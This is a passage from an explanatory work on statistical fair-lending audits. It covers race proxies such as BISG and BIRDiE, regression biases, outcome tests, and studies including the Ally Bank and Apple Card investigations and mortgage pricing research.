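Auditors often want to compare applicants with similar finances, so they use a regression, which estimates the difference between groups after adjusting for other variables. Xin and colleagues worked out what happens when the auditor puts estimated labels into the regression as if they were true. Without other variables, the average outcome for people labeled j is

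Σ (share of people labeled j who belong to k) × (true average of group k),

where the sum runs over all groups k. Each estimate is a mixture of several groups' true averages. Wherever one group forms a large majority, its misclassified members pull the other groups' estimates toward its own.

Xin and colleagues tested this on 1.85 million North Carolina voters, using labels based on first names, surnames and ZIP codes. About 74% of the voters labeled Black had reported being Black, and most of the others were white. The method also labeled almost a third of Black voters as white.

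For the outcome in this test, Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code. Based on self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Mixing alone would have reduced this difference to $1.71, but it rose to $3.42 when the researchers ran the regression on estimated race.

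This happened because the mistakes were related to the price. The method tends to assign people to the largest group where they live, so the voters it labeled Black came disproportionately from heavily Black ZIP codes, where premiums were higher. Even after adjusting for age, gender and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the estimated difference was $2.27, compared with $1.74 using self-reported race. These figures are a poor guide to the likely size of the error in lending, because premiums in this dataset varied only by ZIP code, age and gender, which gives location an unusually large role.

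An auditor can avoid the mixing by putting the probabilities into the regression. Kurbucz (2026) shows in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* that this gives unbiased estimates under two main conditions. The probabilities must be correct among people with the same values of the other variables, and they must add no information about the outcome once the person's group and those variables are known. Labeling each person with their most likely group instead can also make a wrong estimate look precise. In Kurbucz's main simulation, the confidence interval based on labels was 39% narrower than the correct one and contained the true value 1% of the time.

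Names and addresses can easily violate the second condition. If a lender approves more people in rich neighborhoods, two applicants of the same race with different addresses have different chances of approval, and the regression attributes part of that difference to race. In Chen and colleagues' second example it would estimate a gap of 115 points, which is impossible. (The approval rate falls by 46 points from one neighborhood to the other while group a's share falls by 40, and 46/40 is 1.15.)

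### Comparing surnames within a neighborhood

McCartan and colleagues proposed a method that avoids much of the trouble with addresses. It compares people with different surnames who live in the same place. Suppose 100 applicants named Miller and 100 named Washington live in one neighborhood. The Millers there have a 20% probability of belonging to group b, and the Washingtons 90%. The lender approves 66 Millers and 52 Washingtons. If surname makes no difference among neighbors of the same group, then

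0.8p_a + 0.2p_b = 0.66
0.1p_a + 0.9p_b = 0.52,

and the solution is p_a = 70% and p_b = 50%. The gap is 20 points. Weighting the same 200 people would give rates of about 64% and 55%, or half the true gap.

A regression on the probabilities solves equations of the same kind, but any other difference between neighborhoods can distort the answer when it compares people from different ones. Here the neighborhood is the same for everyone, and the calculation relies on differences between surnames. Statisticians call a variable used this way an *instrument*. Since there are far more surnames than racial groups, the auditor has many more equations than unknowns. McCartan and colleagues combine the equations in a model called BIRDiE, which keeps every estimated rate between 0 and 100%.

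The method assumes that surname is unrelated to the decision among people of the same race who live in the same area and share any other characteristics in the model. A loan officer who reacts to foreign-sounding names would violate this assumption. An algorithm that doesn't use names could violate it too, if surnames are related to differences in finances within a racial group. Among Asian Americans, for instance, surnames indicate national origin, which is related to income. McCartan and colleagues suggest sorting surnames into narrower ethnic groups and checking whether the estimate changes much. An auditor who wants to compare equally creditworthy applicants needs a stronger assumption, that surname is also unrelated to creditworthiness within each race and area.

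A test of BIRDiE used a million North Carolina voters, with party registration as the outcome. Black voters were actually 54.6 percentage points more likely than white voters to register as Democrats. Weighting voters by their BISG probabilities gave an estimate of 24.1 points, and assigning each voter to their most likely group gave 32.5. The two versions of BIRDiE gave 47.9 and 48.5. BIRDiE was much more accurate here, but it may do less well on lending data if, within a racial group, surnames are more closely related to credit history than to party.

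Fisher and colleagues, who work at Stratyfy, which sells software to lenders, adapted the approach to credit approval in 2025. They regress approval directly on the racial probabilities, which is simpler than BIRDiE but, with BISG probabilities, requires both surname and address to be unrelated to approval within each racial group. In one of their simulations, living in a particular area changed an applicant's chance of approval by about 30 percentage points, which made the regression less accurate than the simpler methods. They therefore also offer a version that uses only surnames, which doesn't need the assumption about addresses but gives less stable estimates.

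Fisher and colleagues tested these methods on 54,248 applications for home loans in the Los Angeles area in 2023. The public data contain race and census tract but not names, so they drew an artificial surname for each applicant from the census distribution for that person's race. Black applicants' approval rate was 86.9% of white applicants'. Ordinary weighting had a typical error of 10.6 points in this ratio and made the two groups look more equal than they were. With the best version of the regression, the error was 2.2 points.

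Part of this improvement came from a better starting estimate of who applies for mortgages. Hispanic people made up 45% of the area's population but only 17% of the applicants. The improved method adjusted the population's racial makeup to match the applicants' incomes, which brought the assumed Hispanic share down to 26%. The artificial names in the test depended only on race, so the assumption about surnames was guaranteed to hold. The test shows that the method can handle real addresses, but it doesn't show whether real surnames are unrelated to credit approval.

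### Bounds from two biased estimates

An auditor who doubts that surnames and addresses are unrelated to approval can sometimes use the bounds described earlier, whose two ends are the weighted estimate and a regression on the probabilities. Weighting understates group a's advantage if members of a do better than members of b with the same name and address. A regression on the probabilities equals the true gap plus

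E[Cov(D, P(A=a | Z) | A)] / Var(P(A=a | Z)),

so it overstates a's advantage if, within each group, people whose names and addresses are more typical of a have higher approval rates. If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. Elzayn and colleagues used bounds in 2025 to study racial disparities in tax audits, another setting where the agency doesn't record race.

The conditions do not always hold. In Chen and colleagues' second example, people in the richer neighborhood do better within each group, as the regression condition requires, but the lender favors group b within each neighborhood. The two estimates are 18.4 and 115 points, so the true gap of 10 points does not lie between them. To check the condition about neighbors, an auditor would need reliable group labels for at least a sample of applicants.

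### The Ally Bank case

BISG became a political issue because of a case about car loans. Car dealers often arrange loans for their customers and can add a markup to the lender's interest rate. In December 2013, the CFPB and the Justice Department announced a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank, including $80 million for borrowers, over markups that the agencies said were higher for minority borrowers. The agencies had no record of the borrowers' race, so they had estimated it with BISG.

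Lenders and Republicans in Congress attacked the method. Baines and Courchane's study for the lenders' trade group gave them evidence that BISG overstated disparities. In November 2015, the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee published a report on the CFPB's car-loan cases with "junk science" in its subtitle. The CFPB kept bringing such cases, and settled with Honda's finance company and Fifth Third Bank in 2015 and with Toyota's finance company in February 2016.

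The CFPB defended its method in a September 2014 paper, *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity*. It compared BISG's predictions with the race that mortgage applicants reported, and argued that combining surname and address predicted race better than using either alone. But Fisher and colleagues note that the paper did not explain how the CFPB turned the probabilities into estimates of disparity. Zhang later assumed that the agency had put them directly into a regression.

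This omission mattered more than the accuracy of the predictions. BISG mislabels many people, as the critics said, but an estimate of an average difference can still be accurate if the errors are unrelated to the price. The CFPB's comparison didn't check whether they were. If dealers in mostly minority neighborhoods charged everyone higher markups, a regression on BISG probabilities would overstate the difference between borrowers of different races. If minority borrowers paid more than their neighbors, weighting by those probabilities would understate it. Ally had not recorded its borrowers' race, so neither side could check which error was larger.

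## Comparing approvals among applicants with similar finances

An approval gap may only mean that one group had weaker finances, so auditors usually run a regression that adjusts for income, debts and other risk factors. The result depends heavily on which factors they adjust for, and they can include too many as well as too few.

### How the regression works

The auditor fits an equation such as

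P(D=1) = α + β·1{A=a} + γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + …

to the lender's decisions. The term 1{A=a} equals 1 for members of group a and 0 for members of group b, and X₁, X₂ and so on are risk factors. The group coefficient, β, is the estimated difference in approval rates between members of a and b who have the same risk factors. If β is 0.03, group a's approval rate is three percentage points higher.

Some auditors use logistic regression, which gives a ratio of odds. The odds of approval are the approval rate divided by the denial rate. Approval rates of 70% and 60% correspond to odds of 2.33 and 1.5, a ratio of about 1.6.

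Few applicants match exactly on income, debt and credit score. The regression gets around this by assuming a simple relationship, usually a straight line, between each factor and the chance of approval. (An auditor who has only estimated group labels also brings the proxy errors described earlier into β.)

### Leaving out a factor the lender used

Suppose a lender considers whether applicants have missed any payments, but the auditor's file shows only their income, which is the same for everyone.

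| | Lender ignores group | Lender favors group a |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate with no missed payments | 90% for both groups | 90% for a, 80% for b |
| Approval rate with missed payments | 40% for both groups | 40% for a, 30% for b |
| Share with no missed payments | 80% of a, 60% of b | 60% of a, 80% of b |
| Overall approval rate | 80% for a, 70% for b | 70% for both groups |
| β in the auditor's regression | 10 points | 0 |
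| β if missed payments were on file | 0 | 10 points |

The auditor would accuse the lender that ignores group and clear the one that favors a. This is *omitted-variable bias*, and its size follows a simple formula:

estimated β = true β + (effect of the missing factor on approval) × (difference between the groups in that factor).

In both columns, a clean payment record raises the approval rate by 50 points. The estimates are therefore 0 + 50 × 0.2 = 10 points and 10 + 50 × (−0.2) = 0 points. When more factors are recorded, the relevant difference is in approval rates between members of the two groups who match on all of them.

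Coots and colleagues warn that the problem is worse with online lenders, whose models may use thousands of inputs that outsiders never see.

### Adjusting for a factor that doesn't predict repayment

Adjusting for everything on file, an approach known as a kitchen-sink regression, can hide disparities that differences in risk don't explain. Suppose 200 applicants, 100 each from groups a and b, all have a 90% chance of repaying. The lender approves those who live in the west of the city and denies those who live in the east. If 80 members of group a and 30 members of group b live in the west, the approval gap is 50 percentage points, even though all the applicants pose the same risk. Adjusting for where applicants live would make that gap disappear.

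An auditor who adjusts for location will find no gap, because everyone in the west got a loan and nobody in the east did, whatever their group. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) follows the legal scholar Ian Ayres in calling this *included-variable bias*. Ayres's example was *Griggs*, where adjusting for high-school diplomas would have shrunk the racial gap even though the Supreme Court found the diploma requirement unlawful. Similarly, a study of redlining that adjusted for neighborhood would find no discrimination.

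The auditor can't always solve this by dropping location, because location may partly predict repayment. Suppose applicants in the west have lower incomes than those in the east but are more likely to repay at any given income, so that everyone has a 90% chance of repaying. The lender is then giving location more weight than repayment justifies. The auditor would excuse the lender completely by including location in the regression, but would ignore a real difference in risk by leaving it out.

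Jung and colleagues propose a *risk-adjusted regression*. The auditor first uses all the information on file, including group, to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying. She then regresses approval on only group and this estimate. In the example, she would compare people who all have a 90% chance of repaying and find the full 50-point gap.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on police searches. They used records of pedestrian stops in New York from 2008 to 2011 to simulate ten million stops in which the decision to frisk someone depended on everything in the record except race. In the simulation, the odds of being frisked were still 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians, as for white pedestrians who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. A kitchen-sink regression showed similar frisk rates for all three groups, but the estimates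 from the risk-adjusted regression were very close to the true figures.

This method is harder to use in lending because it requires repayment records, which the auditor has only for approved loans. She has to assume that denied applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded details. Jung and colleagues add a third step to test this assumption. The auditor supposes that an unrecorded factor exists, chooses how common it is and how strongly it affects approval and repayment, and checks how much the result changes.

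If the lender uses a fixed approval rule and the auditor has every input, no unrecorded factor influenced the decision, but there may be no approved applicants who resemble the denied ones. In the example, the auditor has no repayment records from the east of the city, so she would have to get them from another lender or guess.

### Why a complete regression clears every blind model

If a lender uses a blind model and the auditor adjusts properly for every input, group membership explains none of the remaining differences in approvals, so β is zero. This correctly indicates that the lender didn't use group membership directly. But β would also be zero for the lender that approved only people in the west, and for the earlier lender that approved only high earners and had an approval gap of 40 points. Coots and colleagues conclude that such regressions can at best detect a direct effect, which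 makes them a poor test for disparate impact in a model that doesn't use race or gender.

Adjusting properly for income is difficult, because a regression can show a gap between groups even when the lender's rule ignores group. Suppose a lender approves only people who earn $6,000 a month. Half of group a earn $2,000 and half earn $6,000, while everyone in group b earns $4,000. A regression that adjusts for income with a straight line gives group a an advantage of 50 percentage points, even though it fits every decision perfectly. The straight line implies a 50% chance of approval at $4,000, halfway between 0% at $2,000 and 100% at $6,000. Nobody in group b is approved, so the shortfall appears as an effect of belonging to b.

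A nonzero β in a regression meant to include every input to the lender's model is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the lender used race. The auditor may have missed an input or chosen the wrong form for the equation, or employees may have overridden the model.

### Significance tests when the output never varies

A regression also gives a standard error for β, which auditors use to judge whether a difference could be due to chance. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, argue that the usual formula for this error is invalid for algorithms. The formula assumes that each price is partly random and measures the randomness by how far prices fall from the regression's predictions. But a pricing program gives the same customer the same price every time. The predictions differ from the actual prices only because the auditor's equation is simpler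 than the program, and the differences may be larger for some kinds of customers than for others.

Huang and Hooker replace the usual formula with

(WᵀW)⁻¹ (Σ wᵢwᵢᵀ rᵢ²) (WᵀW)⁻¹,

where W is the table of variables in the auditor's regression, wᵢ is customer i's row, and rᵢ is the amount by which the regression misses her price. The usual formula uses only the average size of the misses, whereas this one takes account of which customers they belong to. The economist Halbert White published the same formula in 1980 for a different purpose, and standard software offers it as an option called robust standard errors. An auditor who already uses that option has little to correct in an ordinary test of β.

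Huang and Hooker tried the formula on car insurance quotes that ProPublica published in 2017. The data covered 34 Illinois insurers and 923 ZIP codes, and every quote was for the same imaginary 30-year-old schoolteacher. After adjusting for the state's figures on insurance losses and for location in Chicago, every insurer charged more in ZIP codes where most residents were not white, by $34 to $158 a year. The corrected standard errors ranged from 31% smaller to 78% larger than the usual ones, but the price gaps were statistically significant with either.

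The correction mattered far more in a test for proxies. The auditor runs one regression without race and another with it, and checks whether the coefficient on a suspected proxy changes. Auditors usually treat the two coefficients as independent, but both are estimated from the same prices and tend to move together. Correcting for this made the standard error of the change 92% smaller on average. The change became statistically significant for all 34 insurers, when before it had been significant for none, and 16 of them also passed the 10% minimum that Huang and Hooker had set for flagging a company.

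The regression is still incomplete, even with the smaller standard errors. Its only measure of risk was a state average of losses from 2012 to 2014, which insurers had already criticized as a poor substitute for their own risk estimates. The study also had data only on the racial makeup of each ZIP code, not on the race of individuals.

Standard errors also matter less when the auditor has all of a lender's applications for a year. Huang and Hooker treat the customers as a random sample from a larger population, but an auditor who wants to know only what happened that year has the whole population. The estimate of β then has no sampling error, although it can still be biased.

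Huang and Hooker also propose no longer treating "no significant difference" as a pass. Suppose an auditor has 100 applicants from each group and approval rates of 60% and 50%. This 10-point gap isn't statistically significant, but with a million applicants in each group, a gap of 0.2 points would be. They would have the regulator set a tolerance in advance, say five points, and pass a company only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within it. With 100 applicants per group, the 90% interval runs from about −2 to +22 points, so the result would be "insufficient information".

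### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019 a tech entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders described a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits within days, and New York's financial regulator opened an investigation.

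The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no evidence of intentional discrimination or disparate impact. The Department ran a regression on nearly 400,000 applications that New Yorkers submitted between the card's launch in August 2019 and the first complaints, and concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It also read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and had Goldman Sachs explain its decision in each of their cases. Goldman cited factors such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments.

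This is good evidence against the accusation on Twitter that the bank judged women by a different standard. The sample was large enough to detect a difference well under one point if women made up a reasonable share of applicants. The records also showed that Goldman had a program to keep prohibited characteristics out of its model.

The evidence on disparate impact is much weaker. The report doesn't give the estimate of β or the approval rates for women and men before adjustment. It also doesn't list the factors in the regression, so readers can't tell how informative the result is. If the Department included every input to a blind model, the regression would have found no effect of gender no matter how much the model disadvantaged women. If the Department included only the main risk factors, the result is more informative, because it suggests that the other inputs did not, on balance, put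 women at a disadvantage.

The Department reports that spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage. If the husband is named more often, a model that rewards mortgage history will tend to give women lower limits, but a regression that adjusts for mortgage history will show no gap. Goldman could defend using mortgage history if it helps to predict repayment, but the report presents no repayment data for men and women.

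Goldman found that one kind of data failed this test. In the months after the launch, it let some applicants with little or no credit history submit their records of buying Apple devices, and gave those it approved credit limits of up to $2,500. It ended the program after concluding that the data didn't make its credit decisions more accurate. The Department found no violation in the program, which could only help people the bank would otherwise have rejected. If a lender used such data to reject people, a regression that controlled for the data would hide any resulting disparity.

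It is also unclear how the Department knew which applicants were women. Lenders generally can't ask about gender, so the Department probably estimated it, perhaps from first names. Errors in those estimates would usually make a real difference between men and women look smaller.

In the report containing its finding, the New York State Department of Financial Services also warned that lawful factors such as income and credit history can carry past discrimination into present decisions. It did not present the finding as proof that credit scoring is fair.

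### Approvals in the mortgage market

Mortgage studies can use recorded race instead of estimates. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2024, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025), Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo analyzed nearly nine million applications from 2018 and 2019. Their confidential federal data included credit scores, debts and the recommendation of an automated underwriting system. Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which buy or insure many US mortgages, run these systems. The software cannot use race or neighborhood, and lenders can overrule it.

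Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants. The table shows how much more often they denied Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants as Bhutta and colleagues added controls.

| Adjusted for | Black–white gap in denials | Hispanic–white gap in denials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| Automated recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| Also credit score, debts, down payment, income, lender, county and other factors | 2 points | 1 point |

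The remaining gap between Asian and white applicants was 1.4 points. In the early 1990s, a study by Munnell and colleagues that also used detailed financial data found a gap of about eight points for Black and Hispanic applicants. Bhutta and colleagues attribute most of the fall in that gap since then to better compliance with fair-lending law.

Omitted variables may account for part of the last two points. Bhutta and colleagues ran the same kind of regression on the automated recommendations and found that the software was 1.5 points less likely to recommend approval for Black applicants than for white applicants with the same recorded finances. Since the software isn't given applicants' race, the difference must come from information it uses that the researchers didn't have, such as savings. An auditor who didn't know that the software had no data on race could easily have mistaken this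 difference for discrimination.

The analysis of lenders' decisions already controlled for the software's recommendation, so unseen factors can explain the remaining gaps only if lenders are stricter about those factors than the software is. To test this, Bhutta and colleagues measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with white applicants. Stricter lenders had larger unexplained gaps for minority applicants (the correlation was 0.63 for Black applicants), and the least strict lenders had gaps close to zero. Stricter lenders' loans also performed better, even among borrowers with similar recorded finances, which fits the idea that these lenders were screening for real risks.

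But the correlation was just as high for Asian applicants, at 0.65, although the software's recommendations showed almost no unexplained gap for them. Their higher denial rate must therefore have some other cause. Lenders often cited incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. This might be a neutral reason, but loan officers could also have given minority applicants less help with the paperwork. In a separate survey, minority borrowers reported worse service. Strict lenders may also leave more decisions to their staff's judgment, which would give bias more influence.

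Unexplained gaps were no smaller at online mortgage lenders, which rely less on human judgment. The gaps should have been smaller there if prejudiced loan officers were the main cause.

Bhutta and colleagues set out to measure only disparate treatment, and their data show that this reveals little about disparate impact. If lenders had simply followed the automated recommendations, the gap in denial rates between Black and white applicants would still have been about nine percentage points. Adjusting for credit scores and debts removes most of this gap but doesn't show whether the weight given to each factor is appropriate. The researchers question whether lenders' extra requirements are fully justified when the government bears most of the credit risk.

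### Mortgage prices

That government backing lets researchers get around the problem of unseen risk when they study prices. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac cover a lender's losses from default in return for a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and down payment, so the lender has little reason to charge different rates to two borrowers with the same fee. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) compared rates this way for loans from 2009 to 2015 and from 2018 to 2019, using race from federal mortgage records. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid higher rates than other borrowers of equivalent risk, at a total cost of more than $450 million a year.

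Online lenders' racial gaps were about as large as other lenders' on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The gaps were smaller than other lenders' on FHA-insured loans from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. A separate study by Case Western Reserve University and the American Enterprise Institute found little or no racial gap in online lenders' loan terms after adjusting for loan size and the factors that determine the fee, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fintech Mortgage Proven To Reduce Racial Bias In Lending* (2021).

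Bartlett and colleagues are less convincing on approvals. They estimated gaps of seven to ten points, but Bhutta and colleagues point out that this estimate does not adjust for credit scores or other important risk factors. Bhutta and colleagues found a much smaller gap, which suggests that these omissions matter a great deal, although the two studies also used different samples.

Comparing interest rates alone can also make a group's loans look more expensive than they are, because it omits discount points, the upfront fees borrowers can pay to get a lower rate. Hollier (2020), in *Economists Say Mortgage Discrimination is Overblown*, reported on a Federal Reserve study in which Black and Hispanic borrowers' rates were 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points higher than white borrowers', but they also paid fewer discount points, which offset the difference.

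In the 2018 and 2019 data, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained differences of 0.01 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.02 for Hispanic borrowers, or $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan. Upfront fees were also about $40 higher for Black borrowers and $80 higher for Hispanic borrowers. These small differences can add up to a large sum across millions of mortgages. Lenders may charge more to borrowers who compare fewer offers, but Coots and colleagues note that a federal court in Massachusetts refused in 2008 to accept "market forces" as a justification for racial differences in loan terms.

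## Using repayment records to test for bias

An auditor who doesn't know everything a lender knew about its applicants can still check whether borrowers repaid their loans. If the lender held women to a stricter standard than men, the women who barely qualified should have repaid more reliably than the men who barely qualified. But average repayment rates don't show how reliably these borderline borrowers repaid, and nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

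### Becker's outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed this test in 1957. Suppose a lender accepts men with up to a 10% chance of default but women only up to 6%. Among borrowers, the riskiest men then default 10% of the time and the riskiest women 6%. The lender loses money by turning away women with a 7% chance of default, who are safer than some of the men it accepts.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, explain that the outcome test reduces the omitted-variable problem that affects regressions. The auditor doesn't need a record of everything the lender considered, because the test compares borrowers whom the lender judged just good enough for a loan.

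Most auditors can't tell which borrowers barely qualified, so they compare average default rates instead, which can be badly misleading. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. Half of group A's applicants have a 2% risk and half have an 8% risk, while everyone in group B has an 8% risk. They all get loans, and group A defaults at an average rate of 5% and group B at 8%. The lender used the same cut-off for everyone, and the riskiest borrowers in both groups default at 8%, but an auditor comparing the averages might conclude that the lender was easier on group B. Researchers call this problem *infra-marginality*, because the averages include borrowers who were well inside the cut-off.

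Average default rates can also match when a lender holds two groups to different standards. Suppose the lender accepts members of group a with up to a 10% risk of default but members of group b only up to 8%. Half of group a's applicants have a 2% risk and half have a 10% risk. They all get loans and default at an average rate of 6%. Half of group b's applicants have a 6% risk and half have a 9% risk. Only those at 6% get loans, so group b's borrowers also default at 6%, although the lender turned down people at 9% in group b and accepted people at 10% in group a.

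### Combining approval and repayment rates

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose looking at approval rates and repayment rates together. If one group has a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate than another, they infer that it faced a stricter cut-off.

If the lender used the same cut-off for both groups, group b could not have both a lower approval rate and better repayment than group a. If b were the safer group, a larger share of its applicants would qualify, and if it were the riskier group, its borrowers would repay less often. Any other combination of results is inconclusive or points to a stricter cut-off for group a.

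This argument assumes that one group is consistently safer, meaning that the share of applicants who belong to group b either never falls or never rises as the chance of repaying rises. The assumption fails if one group has more very safe applicants and also more very risky ones. In one of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 50% of one group and 38% of the other, and borrowers in the second group repay more often (67% against 62%). The test would wrongly find discrimination. This could happen in practice if lenders had fuller credit files on one group, since a fuller file makes it easier to tell safe applicants from risky ones.

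Simoiu and colleagues give a more worrying example about police searches. Officers search one group of drivers more often than another (71% against 64%) and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches (39% against 44%). They might be searching the first group on weaker suspicion, but the same figures could also arise if they were searching the *second* group on weaker suspicion.

Gaebler and Goel checked their condition in data on law-school applicants, criminal defendants, police stops and applicants to an online lending platform, and it held approximately in all four. When they simulated different cut-offs with these data, the combined test almost never misidentified which group the decision-maker favored, whereas comparing average outcomes alone often did. However, the combined test was often inconclusive, especially when the groups' average risks were far apart.

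An algorithm that applies one cut-off to one score can still fail a test of this kind. Suppose that women whose score predicts a 10% chance of default in fact default 8% of the time, while men with the same score default 10% of the time. With a cut-off at 10%, the lender holds women to a stricter standard without anyone intending it. Repayment records can reveal this mistake, though they can't distinguish it from prejudice.

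### Finding the borderline borrowers

Some lenders assign applications to employees more or less at random, which gives researchers a natural experiment. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, studied a high-cost lender in the UK that assigned first-time applicants in rotation to loan examiners of the same nationality. Some examiners were stricter than others.

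Suppose a strict examiner approves 60 of 100 applicants, and a lenient one approves 70 of 100 similar applicants. If the lenient examiner's loans earn £3,000 more in total, the lender makes an average of £300 each on the ten extra borrowers, who are the borderline ones. A researcher can estimate this average without knowing who they are. The researcher can then repeat the calculation for each group to make Becker's comparison.

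Dobbie and colleagues found that borderline immigrant applicants earned the lender £570 more in long-run profit than borderline native-born applicants, whose profit was only about a quarter as large. Borderline older applicants earned the lender £347 more than younger ones. Men and women were about equally profitable. The lender was therefore too strict with immigrants and older people.

But when Dobbie and colleagues compared defaults on the first loan instead of long-run profits, the bias disappeared. The lender evaluated its examiners on short-run results, and they seem to have responded by avoiding applicants who were likely to miss early payments, even those who would have been profitable over several years. Similarly, a model trained to predict default in the first few months might predict it accurately and still lead the lender to reject good customers from one group.

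A fully automated lender has no strict and lenient examiners to compare, but an auditor who has the risk scores can look at borrowers just inside the cut-off. Without the scores, she could look for a date when the lender loosened its cut-off and study the people who newly qualified, provided nothing else about the applicants or the economy changed at the same time.

### People with no repayment record

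Comparing borderline borrowers shows whether the cut-off was equally strict for each group. To find out how many creditworthy people the lender rejected, an auditor also needs to know whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

As in a risk-adjusted regression, she can assume that they would have repaid as often as similar approved applicants:

P(Y=1 | X, D=0) = P(Y=1 | X, D=1).

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that it is reasonable to treat rejected applicants' repayment outcomes as *missing at random* if the lender always follows a scoring model and the auditor has all its inputs. Statisticians use this term even though the lender did not choose at random. The assumption fails if, for example, employees reject applicants because of court judgments that don't appear in the file.

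Lenders have tried for decades to fill in the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. Usually they train a model on approved applicants and use it to guess whether the rejected ones would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues tested such methods on micro-loans and found only modest improvements in the lender's predictions. They could check this because their data included loans approved at random. Very few earlier studies had such data.

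Random approval is the most convincing remedy, but it is expensive. Kreditech, a German online lender, granted some loans without scoring the applicants. These loans defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of loans it had approved normally, according to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019). A lender is unlikely to do this on a large scale just to help an auditor.

An auditor without such an experiment can calculate a range for the default rate. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) have the researcher state how much the default rate of people without loans could differ from that of borrowers with the same recorded details. Suppose a lender approved 60 of 100 applicants with identical files, and 10% of them defaulted. If the other 40 would have defaulted at least as often, but no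 more than twice as often, the default rate for all 100 would be between 10% and 14%. Other records, such as whether the rejected applicants defaulted on loans from other lenders, can help to set these limits.

Rambachan and colleagues studied personal-loan applications at a large Australian bank, which had repayment records only for applicants who received loans. When they ignored this gap, a standard risk score appeared more accurate for people with higher incomes. They then calculated how different the applicants without loans would have to be from those with loans for this advantage to disappear. The auditor has to judge whether a difference of that size is plausible.

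Their method also covers applicants who turned down an offer, and these can outnumber the borrowers. On the platform that Coots and colleagues audited, only about 15% of the applicants approved between 2021 and 2023 accepted a loan. For the other 85%, the platform had no more evidence about repayment than for the people it rejected.

### Comparing returns instead of defaults

Coots and colleagues avoided part of the infra-marginality problem by testing prices for bias. If a lender charges each borrower according to risk, a safe borrower and a risky one should be about equally profitable.

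In the simplified one-year loan from the beginning, where (1 − p)(1 + i) = 1 + r, suppose the lender wants a 7% return on every loan. It charges 9.2% interest to people with a 2% risk of default and 16.3% to people with an 8% risk. A group with both kinds of borrower and a group with only the riskier kind have different default rates, but the lender earns 7% on each. But if women who are charged 16.3% interest default only 6% of the time, the lender earns 9.3% on their loans. An unusually high return from one group therefore suggests that the lender overcharged it.

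The measure Coots and colleagues used is the internal rate of return, which is the rate r that satisfies

amount lent = Σ (repayment in month t) / (1 + r)^(t/12).

They applied this measure to the platform's 79,251 loans from 2019, all with three-year terms. For each group, they added up the monthly payments, weighting every loan by the borrower's estimated probability of belonging to the group.

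| Group | Default rate | Average annual percentage rate (APR) | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |

Black borrowers paid more than white borrowers, but not enough to offset their higher default rate. They paid about the same as Hispanic borrowers, who defaulted less. Women paid almost exactly as much as men even though they were less likely to default. Coots and colleagues conclude that the platform's prices were relatively favorable to Black borrowers and men, and relatively unfavorable to women.

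### Checking the explanation

Coots and colleagues trained a blind model as a substitute for the platform's risk score. It predicted default accurately for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men, but it predicted far too few defaults for Black borrowers and slightly too many for women. These errors match the pattern of returns, though the platform's own score may not have the same errors.

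Coots and colleagues therefore also compared borrowers who were charged the same APR, since the APR should rise with the platform's own estimate of risk. At any given APR, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. This is probably the best evidence that the platform's model made similar errors. Another auditor could repeat the check without seeing the model, because it requires only prices, repayments and group labels.

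Returns might also differ because the platform wanted more profit from riskier borrowers. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, another version of the audit, says that its argument depends critically on lenders being indifferent to risk, and this platform wasn't. But the platform's target returns were slightly higher for Black borrowers and men, so their loans would have been slightly more profitable if it had priced them correctly. The groups' average targets also differed by only about a tenth of a percentage point, too little to explain gaps of 0.6 points or more.

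The average target return was about 6.8%, below the actual return from every group. If the target and actual returns are comparable, the platform earned more than it aimed for even on loans to Black borrowers, whose prices were favorable only relative to those of other borrowers.

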